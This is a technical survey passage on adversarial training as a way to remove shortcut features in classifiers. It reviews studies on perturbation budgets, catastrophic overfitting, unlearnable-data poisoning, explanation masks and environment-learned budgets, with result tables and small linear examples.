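The adversary lowered accuracy by 7 to 10 points on clean data but by 22 to 37 points on the marked data, so the extra loss probably comes from greater reliance on the pixel. This supports the view that uniform sets can make a model rely more on a shortcut. Here the marked pixel loses about 3% of its strength, while faint but useful features of the photograph may lose most of theirs.

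### A pattern that grows past the budget

The one-pixel shortcut differs from the other patterns in both size and form. Ortiz-Jimenez, de Jorge and colleagues (*Catastrophic overfitting can be induced with discriminative non-robust features*, 2022) kept the form fixed and varied only the size. They gave each CIFAR-10 class its own pattern of broad light and dark areas. Each pattern raised or lowered every pixel value by β. They trained networks on these images with ℓ∞ budgets ε from 2/255 to 8/255.

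When β was below ε, the networks ignored the pattern and classified the photographs about as well as they would have without it. When β was above ε, accuracy on patterned images rose to 100%. Photographs alone do not allow such high accuracy, so the networks were using the pattern.

This is close to the threshold that the linear penalty predicts, at which ε equals β.

The photographs complicate the analysis because they contain their own broad light and dark areas, which overlap with the patterns. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues used multi-step PGD to examine a case where the pattern (β = 8/255) was slightly larger than the budget (ε = 6/255). The pattern was not robust enough by itself, so the network combined it with information from the photograph. Accuracy fell when they removed the pattern and fell again when they replaced it with another class's pattern, but it stayed above chance.

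They then removed from each photograph everything that overlapped with the patterns. Only two outcomes remained: the networks ignored the patterns when β was below ε and ignored the photographs when β was above ε.

These results suggest that adversarial training removes a shortcut only if the perturbation set reaches it, meaning that the set contains perturbations that defeat a classifier relying on the shortcut alone. The budget can be large enough for this without covering the whole pattern, as the ℓ2 results of Tao and colleagues show. If the set contains no such perturbations, that classifier is already robust and training does not need to replace it. The budget required depends on the photographs as well as the pattern, since a cluttered image can make a pattern easier to disrupt.

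### When the adversary's search fails

Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues were mainly interested in the case where β is close to ε. They used adversarial training with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes less computation than PGD because it replaces the repeated steps with a single one. FGSM computes the gradient once and moves every pixel by the full budget in the direction that appears to increase the loss.

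This saves most of the computation, but it sometimes ends in catastrophic overfitting. The network becomes more robust for a while, then within a few iterations a multi-step attack can fool it on every image, even though it still withstands the single-step attack used in training.

On unmodified CIFAR-10, the collapse happened at a budget of 8/255 but not at 4/255 or 6/255. Adding a pattern with strength β close to the budget ε caused it at both smaller budgets. Much weaker patterns did not cause it, because the networks did not use them. Much stronger patterns did not cause it either, because the networks could use them robustly.

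In the case with β = 8/255 and ε = 6/255, the collapse came around the eighth pass through the data:

1. At first the single-step network used both the pattern and the photograph, like the PGD network. Neither source was robust enough alone.
2. Combining the two made the network more non-linear. Its loss curved more and more sharply around each training image.
3. FGSM assumes that the loss is nearly straight over the whole step. Once the curvature was high enough, its perturbations no longer found the network's weaknesses.
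4. With no effective adversary, the network stopped using the photograph and relied on the pattern alone, as it would have done under ordinary training.

The measurements fit this account. The curvature of the collapsed network was about 100 times that of the PGD network. The FGSM perturbations resembled the planted patterns before the collapse but looked like noise afterwards, even though the network then depended entirely on the patterns. When Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues removed the overlap between photographs and patterns, the curvature stayed low and no collapse occurred.

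The two training methods used the same images and perturbation set and differed only in how they searched the set. It is therefore not enough for the set to contain a perturbation that defeats the shortcut, because training penalises the shortcut only if the adversary finds that perturbation.

A stronger search does not always expose the problem. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, some collapsed networks seemed robust even to multi-step PGD, but AutoAttack, a collection of different attacks, showed that they were not.

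Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues believe that easy features also cause the collapses on unmodified data. They saw the same sharp rise in curvature on ordinary CIFAR-10. Removing fine detail from the images prevented the collapse at 8/255 and raised robust accuracy from 0% to 47.0%, close to the 49.7% that PGD training achieved. It did not help at 16/255, so fine detail cannot be the only cause.

### Patterns that survive within the budget

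Some patterns do harm even when the budget covers them and the adversary searches well. In *Can Adversarial Training Be Manipulated By Non-Robust Features?* (2022), Tao, Feng and colleagues planted patterns that strengthen evidence for the correct class, and called them hypocritical because they seem helpful. They computed the patterns using a network made slightly robust by brief adversarial training with a budget of 2/255. The patterns changed each pixel by up to 8/255, the usual budget for adversarial training.

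| Training images | Training budget | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (AutoAttack) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 8/255 | 82.2% | 47.0% |
| With hypocritical pattern | 8/255 | 88.1% | 35.4% |
| With hypocritical pattern | 14/255 | 80.0% | 48.6% |

The patterns lowered robust accuracy by more than 11 points but raised accuracy on clean images. The same happened on three other image datasets. Four earlier kinds of planted pattern lowered robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 by at most about two points.

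The exaggeration example from the previous section, with one strong feature and many weak ones, explains the result. The hypocritical pattern adds ε to every feature, and an adversary with budget ε removes it, leaving each weak feature at its true strength η. The best linear classifier under attack therefore relies on all the weak features. This is ideal for accuracy on clean data but offers no protection when an adversary attacks those features at test time.

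Suppose η is 0.01, the noise has standard deviation 0.32, there are 30,000 weak features, and the adversary can move each feature by 0.02. By the formulas in the 2022 paper, this classifier gets at most 0.1% of examples right under attack. A classifier that uses only the strong feature gets 99.9% right.

In this model, adversarial training needs a budget of ε + η to eliminate the weak features. For any data, 2ε is enough. A training image lies within ε of its original, and a test-time attack can move the original by up to ε, so every attacked version lies within 2ε of the training image. Tao and colleagues found that a budget of 14/255, or 1.75 times the size of the pattern, gave the best robust accuracy with PGD training but lowered clean accuracy from 88.1% to 80.0%.

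This experiment doesn't contradict Theorem 1, which concerns accuracy on clean data. The networks seem to have learned faint features that also occur in clean photographs and help classify them, so the experiment doesn't show that an artificial shortcut survived. Whether those features count as shortcuts depends on what the designer wants. The result matters most to a designer who wants robust accuracy and assumes that matching the pattern's size is enough.

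Wen, Zhao and colleagues (2023) present a more direct challenge in *Is Adversarial Training Really a Silver Bullet for Mitigating Data Poisoning?*, because their patterns lower accuracy on clean images. They report that accuracy on CIFAR-10 drops by 13.31% when the pattern size and the training budget are both 8/255. They say this is seven times the effect of earlier methods and equivalent to throwing away 83% of the training data.

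Wen and colleagues' method makes different classes look alike to a network. *A Survey on Unlearnable Data* (2025) describes two versions, both of which work on a network's internal representation of the images. One pushes each training image away from the centre of its own class, and the other pulls it towards the centre of the nearest other class. Images from different classes then share what Wen and colleagues call entangled features.

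A shortcut makes the training task too easy, while an entangled pattern makes it harder by weakening the link between the images and their labels. Theorem 1 still holds, but entanglement raises the error under attack on the altered images, so the theorem's bound allows a large loss of accuracy.

Wen and colleagues therefore refute the idea that a sufficient budget makes altered training data harmless, but not the narrower claim that it removes shortcuts. The evidence for that claim is fairly strong for small planted patterns. When a multi-step adversary could reach the pattern and the photographs remained informative, training recovered nearly all the accuracy that the same procedure achieves on clean data. Training can still fail, as with the slab data, when the remaining features are hard to learn under attack.

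Newer methods for making data unlearnable rely less on faint low-level patterns. The 2025 survey describes DH, a scheme that hides whole images with recognisable content inside the training images, because common augmentations easily disrupt simpler patterns. It is harder to judge from the size of the pixel changes alone whether the perturbation set reaches this hidden content, since a network may respond to it as it does to the visible photograph.

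Another method in the survey, PUE, is based on the finding that slightly changing the weights of a network trained on unlearnable data can restore its performance. So although low accuracy on clean images in these experiments shows that the shortcut dominates the network's predictions, the network may still have learned useful features of the photographs that are easy to recover.

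## Who decides which features get large budgets?

Tao and colleagues could give the digit a large budget because they had planted it and knew where it was. Photographs, medical scans and customer records don't come with their shortcuts labeled, so a designer who wants a shaped set needs another way to identify them. Researchers have tried three sources: people who mark the irrelevant parts of each input, statistics of the training data, and comparisons between datasets from different settings.

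### Marks on irrelevant pixels

Heo, Piratla and colleagues (2023), in *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations*, start from images that carry a mask m, which is 1 at every irrelevant pixel and 0 elsewhere. Training minimises

L(x, y) + α · max_{‖δ‖∞ ≤ κ} L(x + m ⊙ δ, y),

where ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel and α sets how much the attacked image counts relative to the original. Marked pixels have a budget of κ and all others a budget of zero. Because each image has its own mask, the shape of the perturbation set changes from image to image.

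Heo and colleagues approximate the maximum in three ways:

- **Random noise.** They add Gaussian noise to the marked pixels and average the loss over several draws.
- **Gradient attack.** They run PGD on the marked pixels only.
- **Interval bounds.** They give each marked pixel the range from κ below its value to κ above it, then compute the range that each unit can take, layer by layer, up to the class scores. The loss uses the lowest possible score for the correct class and the highest for every other class. It can overstate the damage that an adversary could do but never understates it. The ranges become too loose in large networks, so the method suits only small ones.

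The main alternative is to penalise the network's gradient with respect to the marked pixels instead of perturbing the image, so that small changes to those pixels have little effect on the output. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez proposed this in 2017.

Heo and colleagues argue that the gradient penalty is unreliable because a gradient describes the network only at one point. They trained a three-layer network on points in a plane, with the vertical coordinate as the shortcut. The gradient penalty made the decision boundary vertical near each training point, as intended, but the boundary still curved in between. It straightened only when they also penalised large weights, but that smooths the whole network and can prevent it from learning a complicated core feature. Interval bounds gave a nearly vertical boundary without a weight penalty.

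### What the marks achieved

Heo and colleagues tested the methods on three datasets with known shortcuts:

- **Decoy-MNIST** places a handwritten digit next to a block whose colour reveals the label. The two halves swap places at random. In the test images, the colour points to a different class.
- **Plant** contains photographs of healthy and diseased leaves. Networks pick up cues from the nutrient solution behind the leaf, so the test images have a constant background.
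- **ISIC** contains photographs of skin lesions. About half of the benign ones show a coloured patch, which networks learn to treat as a sign that the lesion is harmless.

The table gives accuracy on the worst group, averaged over three runs. The groups are classes in the first two datasets and combinations of class and patch in ISIC.

| Training | Decoy-MNIST | Plant | ISIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10.5% | 54.8% | 55.9% |
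| Gradient penalty | 46.2% | 68.2% | 60.2% |
| Random noise | 19.5% | 64.5% | 55.2% |
| Gradient attack | 51.4% | 78.5% | 64.4% |
| Interval bounds | 47.6% | 73.8% | 64.2% |
| Gradient attack and gradient penalty | 95.8% | 76.7% | 67.5% |
| Interval bounds and gradient penalty | 95.0% | 80.1% | 65.2% |

Both adversarial methods beat the gradient penalty on every dataset, though only narrowly on Decoy-MNIST. They also beat random noise. A fourth test used a small, six-class subset of Salient ImageNet. There the gradient attack raised a score for relative sensitivity to the core region from 47.9 to 58.7, and adding the gradient penalty raised it to 65.0. Accuracy fell from 96.4% to 94.6%.

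Heo and colleagues use a small regression problem to explain why random noise is weak. In it, D irrelevant features equal the label exactly, and one relevant feature equals the label plus noise of variance 1/K. Training adds independent noise of variance 1 to each irrelevant feature. The fitted linear model gives weight 1/(D + K) to each irrelevant feature and K/(D + K) to the relevant one. With K = 100, the irrelevant features get about 1% of the total weight if there is only one of them, half if there are 100, and 90% if there are 900. The noise averages out over many features, so the model can rely on them together.

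They present this as a general drawback of robust training when the marked region is large. In a linear model, however, it applies only to random noise, because spreading the same total weight over more features doesn't reduce the ℓ∞ penalty. In a deep network, the difficulty would have to come from the search for the worst change, which may fail to find it in a large region.

Heo and colleagues explain the middling results on Decoy-MNIST this way, since half the image is irrelevant. But the digit half in the experiment by Tao and colleagues had 3,072 values, and PGD removed that shortcut almost completely, so size alone can't be the reason. One difference is that the objective used on Decoy-MNIST keeps the ordinary loss on the unaltered image, which still rewards the network for using the decoy. The random swapping of the two halves, the choice of network and the size of κ may matter too.

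Measurements of the trained networks show why the combination worked much better. With the gradient penalty alone, the typical gradient on the decoy half was only 0.0023, but it was still about a quarter of the gradient on the digit half, because the penalty had flattened the network's response to the whole image. With interval bounds alone, the ratio of decoy gradient to digit gradient was only 0.05, but the decoy gradient itself was 6.7. Training with both terms kept both the decoy gradient and the ratio low.

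The ISIC results are less encouraging when broken down by group.

| Training | Benign, no patch | Benign, with patch | Cancerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 55.9% | 96.5% | 79.6% |
| Gradient penalty | 67.1% | 99.0% | 63.2% |
| Gradient attack | 65.4% | 99.0% | 71.7% |
| Gradient attack and gradient penalty | 69.6% | 98.8% | 70.4% |

Even the best combination leaves a gap of 29 points between benign images with and without a patch, down from 41. Part of the gap may be harmless, because the lesions in the patched images tend to appear at a smaller scale and may be easier to classify. But the combination also lowers accuracy on cancerous images by about nine points. Some of this loss comes from giving up the shortcut, because no cancerous image has a patch, and a network that relies on the patch is more likely to predict "cancerous" when the patch is absent.

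The masks may also limit what training can achieve, because they mark the patch in images that have one and nothing in the others. The adversary can therefore weaken a patch on a benign image but cannot add one to a cancerous image, which would most directly contradict the rule "patch means benign".

Drawing a mask by hand for every image takes a lot of work. A program can sometimes produce the masks if the shortcut is easy to recognise. Salient ImageNet used the activations of individual neurons to help people mark tens of thousands of images. The designer may also need some data in which the shortcut fails. For Decoy-MNIST, Heo and colleagues chose their settings on validation images whose decoys pointed to the wrong class.

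### Attacking the gradient instead of the prediction

Two of the co-authors of that work returned to the problem in 2025. Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (2025), in *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*, keep the masks but change what the adversary attacks. A feature attribution is a score for how much each feature matters to a prediction, and they use the gradient as that score. Their adversary looks for a change to the marked pixels that makes the gradient on those pixels as large as possible:

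L(x, y) + λ · max_{‖ξ‖ ≤ ε} ‖m ⊙ ∇f(x + m ⊙ ξ)‖.

This extends the older gradient penalty from a single point to a whole region. If the gradient on the marked pixels is at most δ* throughout the region, moving those pixels a distance ε changes the output by at most δ*ε. Ghitu and colleagues derive a slightly looser bound.

Unlike adversarial training, the method penalises any response to the marked pixels, even one too weak to change a prediction. In a linear model the gradient is the same everywhere, so the maximum has no effect and the penalty is λ times the Euclidean length of the marked coefficients. An ℓ2 attack on the marked features with a budget of λ would lower the margin by the same amount. So λ acts as the budget, while ε determines how far from each image a network's response must stay flat.

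Ghitu and colleagues approximate the maximum by random sampling, by a gradient search similar to PGD, or by interval bounds on the gradient itself. As written, their formulas for these approximations measure how much the gradient changes within the region, not how large it is. A linear model that relied entirely on the shortcut would therefore receive no penalty, since its gradient never changes. The results suggest that their training also penalised the size of the gradient, as the main objective requires.

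The next table again gives worst-group accuracy. This version of Decoy-MNIST has a small grey patch in one corner instead of a decoy that fills half the image, so its figures cannot be compared with the earlier ones.

| Training | Decoy-MNIST | Plant | ISIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 22.4% | 52.5% | 51.7% |
| Gradient penalty at one point | 85.4% | 64.8% | 63.0% |
| Interval bounds on predictions | 83.7% | 72.4% | 69.6% |
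| Interval bounds and gradient penalty | 88.1% | 76.0% | 70.9% |
| Gradient over a region, random sampling | 88.9% | 66.5% | 78.2% |
| Gradient over a region, gradient search | 89.5% | 79.2% | 66.7% |
| Gradient over a region, interval bounds | 94.7% | 82.3% | 71.5% |

The version with interval bounds is the most consistent, though on ISIC its lead over the earlier combination is much smaller than the variation between runs. The comparison also leaves out the gradient attack combined with a gradient penalty, which was the strongest method on ISIC in Heo and colleagues' experiments.

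A perturbation set for text can be shaped by limiting which words the adversary may replace. In a test on film reviews, Ghitu and colleagues put the word "spielberg" at the start of every positive training review and "jonah" at the start of every negative one. In the test reviews, they inserted one of the two words at random. Their adversary could only replace words on a list of known shortcuts with other words from that list. Worst-group accuracy rose from 0.1% with ordinary training to 64.7% with the simple gradient penalty and 83.0% with the gradient search, though the last two figures varied a lot between runs.

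They also tested incomplete and faulty masks. On Decoy-MNIST, removing masks made almost no difference to the version with interval bounds until none were left. Inaccurate masks did more harm than missing ones. Enlarging a mask was the worst error because it then also covered core features, while shrinking it had little effect. They conclude that a few accurate masks are better than many careless ones.

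One check by Ghitu and colleagues casts doubt on how much the masks contributed to earlier results. Many of the methods that use masks also use weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights. When Ghitu and colleagues reduced the number of masks but left the weight decay unchanged, the worst-group accuracy of those methods hardly fell. They suspect that weight decay either accounts for most of these methods' performance or is at least essential to it.

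Even perfect masks cover only the shortcuts that someone has noticed. Ghitu and colleagues cite earlier work in which networks that gave up one shortcut relied more on another. An unmarked shortcut has a budget of zero, so it gets the same protection as the core features.

### Budgets from training statistics

Erdemir and colleagues compute the budgets from the data, so nobody has to mark individual inputs. Their aim is to protect classifiers from people who try to evade them, and they reason that more important features should get larger budgets. They measure importance in two ways:

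- **Correlation.** They take the Pearson correlation ρ_i between feature i and the label, a number from −1 to 1, and set the weight of the feature in proportion to 1/|ρ_i|. The budget is therefore proportional to |ρ_i|.
- **Shapley values.** A Shapley value is a feature's average contribution to the output of a trained model. The budget is proportional to its absolute value.

In a third method, experts decide which features the adversary can change. Attackers can pad a malicious program with extra bytes without changing what it does. Padding affects only three groups of features, which describe the file's byte counts and sections, so the expert mask lets the adversary change only those.

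For each comparison, Erdemir and colleagues matched the average Euclidean length of the perturbations, so the sets differed in shape but not in overall size. They then tested the models against attacks that other researchers had designed. These attacks produced 9,000 files by modifying working Windows malware, and 155 altered loan applications for the credit risk test. The table shows how often the models still recognised the attacked examples as malicious, risky or spam.

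| Task and average perturbation size | Ordinary training | Uniform set | Correlation | Shapley | Expert mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windows malware, 11 | 73% | 89.3% | 90.0% | 90.3% | 92.9% |
| Windows malware, 25 | 73% | 88.4% | 89.7% | 89.5% | 95.8% |
| Credit risk, 0.3 | 60% | 66.4% | 68.0% | 67.6% | – |
| Twitter spam, 0.3 | 17.5% | 58.3% | 65.0% | 66.5% | – |
| Twitter spam, 1 | 17.5% | 87.3% | 92.0% | 91.4% | – |

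Budgets set by statistical rules gave small gains on malware and credit risk and larger ones on spam. An expert mask based on what attackers can change helped much more. At the largest malware budget, it beat the uniform set by over seven points, compared with about one point for the two statistical rules.

Another version uses the covariance of the features, so the budgets apply to directions in feature space instead of single features. Against an attack on PDF malware, its defense success rate was 92.9%, compared with 87.4% for a uniform set. But on Twitter spam at a perturbation size of 0.7, the version based on legitimate accounts scored 89.1%, slightly below the uniform set's 89.6%.

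### Why correlation cannot pick out a shortcut

These experiments measure resistance to attack, and none of them tests whether training removed a shortcut. The linear model suggests that training with the correlation rule would not remove one.

Suppose the two classes are equally common, with labels +1 and −1, and every feature has mean zero and variance 1. The correlation ρ_i is then the average of y·x_i, which measures how strongly feature i points towards the label. A budget of c|ρ_i| reduces that strength by the same fraction c for every feature.

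For example, let a shortcut have a correlation of 0.9 with the label and a core feature a correlation of 0.5.

| Budgets | Shortcut's remaining strength | Core feature's remaining strength | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 0.50 | 1.8 |
| 0.3 on each feature | 0.60 | 0.20 | 3.0 |
| 0.3 times the correlation | 0.63 | 0.35 | 1.8 |

The correlation rule avoids the uniform set's tendency to favour the stronger feature, but it leaves the shortcut's advantage unchanged. Raising c doesn't help, because both features keep some strength while c is below 1 and lose all of it at 1. Erdemir and colleagues use ellipsoids instead of boxes, but the attack still depends only on each feature's contribution ρ_iθ_i, so it treats a shortcut and a core feature with equal contributions the same way.

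Adversarial training favours the core feature only if the budget is larger relative to feature strength for the shortcut than for the core feature. We cannot use correlation with the label to decide which feature gets the larger relative budget, because both features correlate with the label in training.

Shapley values behave differently because they measure how much a trained model relies on each feature. The networks that Shah and colleagues trained used only the simple feature, so that feature would get nearly all of the budget, and adversarial training might well remove it. This would be the desired result if the simple feature were the shortcut. But if a model already relied on the core feature, the same rule would direct the attack at the core feature, so someone still has to judge which features the model should use.

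### Budgets learned from several environments

A shortcut often gives itself away when the setting changes. Most waterbirds in one collection of photographs may appear over water, while those in another appear mainly in zoos. Liu, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Stable Adversarial Learning under Distributional Shifts*, use such differences to learn the budgets. (They are not the Liu and colleagues who studied why adversarial training collapses at large budgets.)

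Their method needs labelled data from at least two settings, called environments. It assumes that the features divide into a stable group S and an unstable group V, such that

E[Y | S, V] = E[Y | S],

with the same right-hand side in every environment. In other words, a model that knows the stable features gains nothing on average from the unstable ones, and the relation between the stable features and the label never changes. Nobody has to say which features belong to which group.

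The adversary pays a price of ‖w ⊙ (x′ − x)‖² for moving an input from x to x′, where w holds one weight per feature. A large weight again means a small budget. The limit applies to the average price over the whole dataset, so the adversary may move some examples far and others hardly at all. In practice, Liu and colleagues subtract λ times the price from the adversary's objective instead of enforcing a strict limit. Training alternates between the model and the weights:

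1. With the weights fixed, change each training example by gradient ascent to raise its loss, minus the price of the change.
2. Update the model on the changed examples.
3. Compute the model's loss in each environment. Add the average loss to α times the largest difference between any two environments.
4. Estimate how this total would respond to each weight. A weight affects the changed examples, these affect the model, and the model affects the losses, so the estimate follows that chain backwards.
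5. Adjust the weights to lower the total, keep every weight at 1 or above with the smallest equal to 1, and return to step 1.

If a model relies on an unstable feature, its loss differs between environments. A larger budget on that feature reduces this reliance, which narrows the difference. A large budget on a stable feature mostly raises the average loss, so the weight on that feature goes up instead.

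Liu and colleagues prove that the resulting set lies inside the uniform set with the same limit. The weights never fall below 1, so every change counts at least as much toward the limit as it would in the uniform set. The proof shows that the adversary wastes less of its budget, but not that the learned weights protect the right features.

### What the learned budgets achieved

The toy example has one stable feature S and one unstable feature V, with

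Y = 5S + S² + noise and V = αY + noise.

The training data contain 180 points with α = 1 and 20 points with α = −0.1. The test environments use values of α from −2 to 2. Ordinary linear regression gives V a large coefficient and makes large errors when α changes. With a uniform set, both coefficients shrink as the limit grows, so the predictions become steadier but remain poor. With learned weights, V's coefficient shrinks while S's barely changes, and the errors are the smallest and most even.

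Strictly speaking, the toy example violates the method's assumption, because V comes from Y and so carries information about the noise in Y that S does not contain. The method worked anyway, so the assumption is probably stronger than necessary.

A larger simulation generates V from Y in a similar way, and the link between them is weaker in the test environments than in training. Liu and colleagues compare their method with invariant risk minimisation (IRM). IRM uses the same environments but no adversary, and looks for a single model that is optimal in all of them. The table gives prediction errors in the last training environment and the last test environment.

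| Method | 9 stable, 1 unstable: training | 9 stable, 1 unstable: test | 5 stable, 5 unstable: training | 5 stable, 5 unstable: test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regression | 0.298 | 0.580 | 0.341 | 0.824 |
| Uniform set | 0.332 | 0.596 | 0.399 | 1.165 |
| IRM | 0.325 | 0.394 | 0.329 | 0.504 |
| Learned weights | 0.288 | 0.294 | 0.331 | 0.458 |

Learned weights kept the error almost constant when one feature was unstable. With five unstable features, their error rose by more than a third, though less than with any other method. The uniform set did worse than ordinary regression in both tests, which fits the evidence that uniform ℓ2 sets can make a regression model rely more on shortcuts.

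Using real house sales, Liu and colleagues trained on houses built between 1900 and 1919 and tested on six periods up to 2015. Learned weights gave the lowest average error and the least variation between periods. In the two earliest periods, which resemble the training data, learned weights did slightly worse than IRM and the uniform set.

The results on images are much weaker. In a coloured version of MNIST, a digit's colour predicts its class in training but predicts the opposite class in the test. One training environment had 20,000 images and the other had 500.

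| Method | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 8.5% |
| Uniform set | 48% |
| IRM | 51% |
| Learned weights | 57% |
| Guessing | 50% |

Liu and colleagues flipped 20% of the labels at random, so a network that used only the digit's shape would score about 80%. With learned weights, accuracy was less than a quarter of the way from chance to 80%. The weights applied to 128 features that a convolutional network had extracted, and such features don't necessarily separate colour from shape.

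The method also depends on how the environments differ. If a shortcut has the same relation to the label in all of them, as the digit does in the stacked images, relying on it creates no difference in loss between environments, and the average-loss term favours keeping it. The method may also attack a core feature as though it were a shortcut if that feature's relation to the label varies. For instance, the value of an extra bathroom could legitimately change with the age of a house.

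### Why not remove the shortcut directly?

It seems that anyone who knows a shortcut well enough to give it a large budget could delete it and skip adversarial training. For example, a designer could blank out the digit half of the stacked images. The strength of this objection depends on where the budgets come from.

Deletion is most directly applicable to masks, since a program can blank every marked pixel. But in ISIC, blanking would leave patch-shaped holes only in benign images, and the network could use those holes as a new shortcut. An adversary with a large enough budget can instead fill the region with something that looks like skin, which destroys the cue. Deletion also creates a problem at test time, when new images arrive without masks. If only some training images have masks, deletion leaves the shortcut intact in the rest. But a network that has learned to ignore marked patches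 may ignore unmarked ones too, as the Decoy-MNIST results suggest.

These are good reasons to expect an advantage, but the experiments don't measure it. Neither Heo and colleagues nor Ghitu and colleagues report training a network on images with the marked pixels blanked or replaced with pixels from other images. Such a network might do very well on the plant data, where the test images have a constant background.

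The objection doesn't apply to the correlation and Shapley rules, but only because they never identify a shortcut. The expert mask for malware does single out particular features, but those features are useful. Byte counts help to recognise ordinary malware even though an attacker can manipulate them. At the largest budget, the model trained with the expert mask still classified 95.7% of unmodified files correctly, compared with 96.6% after ordinary training. Erdemir and colleagues don't report the accuracy of a model without those features, so the size of the benefit of keeping them is unknown.

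Learning the budgets from environments gives the best answer to the objection, because the designer doesn't need to know what the shortcut is, only how to divide the data so that the shortcut varies and the core features don't. Splitting houses by year of construction, for example, reflects a belief about what changes over time, but it takes much less knowledge than listing the unstable features.

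The adversary may not be essential once the environments are available. In another simulation, where biased sampling creates the shortcut, the average error was 0.572 for ordinary regression, 0.477 for IRM and 0.452 for learned weights. IRM therefore achieved about four fifths of the improvement that learned weights made over ordinary regression, without perturbing any inputs. It achieved about two thirds in the last test environment of the simulation with nine stable features and one unstable one. A designer could also use the learned weights only to find the unstable features, then drop them and train in the ordinary way, but Liu and colleagues do not test this.

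## What if the shortcut is not a separate part of the input?

Masks, word lists and per-feature budgets work best when the shortcut occupies a separate part of the input, as the digit does in the stacked images. In an ordinary photograph, colour, lighting and texture affect the same pixels as the object, so an adversary that changes those pixels may damage both the shortcut and the core feature.

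### Turning the two-feature example by 45 degrees

In the two-feature example from the first section, the shortcut had strength 1, the core feature had strength 0.2, and each was a separate input. Suppose instead that the inputs x₁ and x₂ each mix the two features. The shortcut lies along the direction (1, 1)/√2 and the core feature along (1, −1)/√2, with the same strengths as before. Every example then has (x₁, x₂) = y · (1.2, 0.8)/√2 ≈ y · (0.85, 0.57).

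A linear model has coefficients θ₁ and θ₂ on the two measurements. Its reliance on each feature is

θ_s = (θ₁ + θ₂)/√2 for the shortcut, and θ_c = (θ₁ − θ₂)/√2 for the core feature.

A model that uses only the core feature needs θ₁ = 0.71 and θ₂ = −0.71. With separate budgets ε₁ and ε₂, the worst-case margin is

0.85θ₁ + 0.57θ₂ − ε₁|θ₁| − ε₂|θ₂|.

Both measurements point towards the label, so a negative coefficient reduces the margin on clean data. The attack then reduces it further, by as much as it would for a positive coefficient of the same size, so a negative coefficient is never worthwhile, whatever the budgets. If each budget is at least as large as the strength of its measurement, no classifier has a positive worst-case margin. Otherwise, neither of the best coefficients is negative, and at least one is positive.

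So θ_s is always positive and at least as large as θ_c. The shortcut is also five times as strong, so it contributes at least five times as much to the score and determines every prediction.

A perturbation set that extends 1.1 along the shortcut direction and in no other direction gives a worst-case margin of (1 − 1.1)θ_s + 0.2θ_c for non-negative θ_s, as in the original example. The best model then uses only the core feature.

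| Perturbation set | Best (θ₁, θ₂) | Shortcut θ_s | Core θ_c | Accuracy with the shortcut randomised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (0.83, 0.55) | 0.98 | 0.20 | 50% |
| 0.3 on each measurement | (0.90, 0.44) | 0.94 | 0.33 | 50% |
| 0.78 on each measurement | (1, 0) | 0.71 | 0.71 | 50% |
| 1.1 along the shortcut direction | (0.71, −0.71) | 0 | 1 | 100% |

Budgets of 0.78 are just large enough for the adversary to move an input by 1.1 along the shortcut direction. But they also let it move the input just as far along the core direction, which is far more than the core feature can withstand.

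The rotation also changes the effect of the ℓ∞ ball. A budget of 0.3 on each feature eliminated the core feature before the rotation, but the same budget now raises the core coefficient from 0.20 to 0.33. This is because an ℓ∞ ball treats the measurements alike, but not necessarily the features. The rotation doesn't change the effect of an ℓ2 ball, because a rotated disc is the same disc.

### Budgets for directions

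The set ‖Ωδ‖ ≤ ε can describe budgets along any directions if Ω is a full matrix instead of a diagonal one. To find what the attack costs a linear model, write z = Ωδ. The adversary may then choose any z of norm at most ε, and its effect on the score is

θ·δ = θ·(Ω⁻¹z) = (Ω⁻ᵀθ)·z,

where Ω⁻ᵀ is the inverse of Ω, transposed. The largest reduction in the margin is therefore ε‖Ω⁻ᵀθ‖*. For a diagonal matrix the transpose makes no difference, and this is the formula for weighted norms.

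With the ℓ∞ norm and ε = 1, each row of Ω can be a feature's direction divided by the perturbation budget along it. Budgets of 1.1 along the shortcut and 0.01 along the core feature give the rows (0.64, 0.64) and (70.7, −70.7). The attack then lowers the margin by 1.1|θ_s| + 0.01|θ_c|, as it would if the two features were separate inputs.

Choosing the matrix is harder than choosing two budgets because the designer has to know the directions. Erdemir and colleagues take them from the covariance matrix Σ of the data, so that perturbations preserve the correlations between features. With an ℓ2 norm, the penalty is ε√(θᵀΣθ), which is ε times the standard deviation of the model's score. This penalty discourages the model from relying on whatever varies most, whether or not it is a shortcut. In the rotated example, the training data contain only two distinct points, and nothing about them singles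 out the direction (1, 1)/√2.

### How far results on separated features carry over

Shah and colleagues applied a random rotation to their 50-dimensional slab data, which spreads each feature over all the input variables. A budget of roughly 0.18 on every variable would let an adversary move the simple feature by 1, but it would also let the adversary move any other feature by about as much. Per-variable budgets therefore could not have isolated the simple feature, although a full matrix built from the known rotation could have. Their adversarial runs on slabs used an ℓ2 ball, which rotation leaves unchanged, so the rotation did not affect the results.

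Moayeri and colleagues' theorem assumes that shortcut features occupy separate coordinates of the input. They say it may not cover shortcuts like colour, but defend the assumption because it fits many cases, such as backgrounds and stray objects.

Their conclusion about ℓ2 training still holds when a rotation spreads the shortcut across several inputs, because rotating the inputs changes neither the Euclidean length of the coefficients nor the prediction error. Their conclusions about ℓ1 and ℓ∞ training depend on the axes, so a rotation can change them. None of these conclusions covers shortcuts that combine with the object non-linearly, as lighting does when it changes the shadows on a face.

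The artificial colour shortcut that made their networks harder to attack covers every pixel. They added 0.25 to all the values in one colour channel of CIFAR-10 images, usually red for the first five classes and green for the other five. Strengthening the link between colour and class raised accuracy under attack by up to four times as much as it raised clean accuracy.

This tint lies along a single direction in each channel, though no pixel mask could isolate it. Its ℓ2 length is 8, and Wu and colleagues used budgets of 0.5 to 2 on the same dataset, so a perturbation within an ℓ2 ball of that size could remove at most a quarter of the tint. An adversary that could only add one constant to each channel, up to 0.25, could turn a red tint green and leave the object's outlines almost intact. Moayeri and colleagues did not train a network against such perturbations.

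### One perturbation for a whole domain

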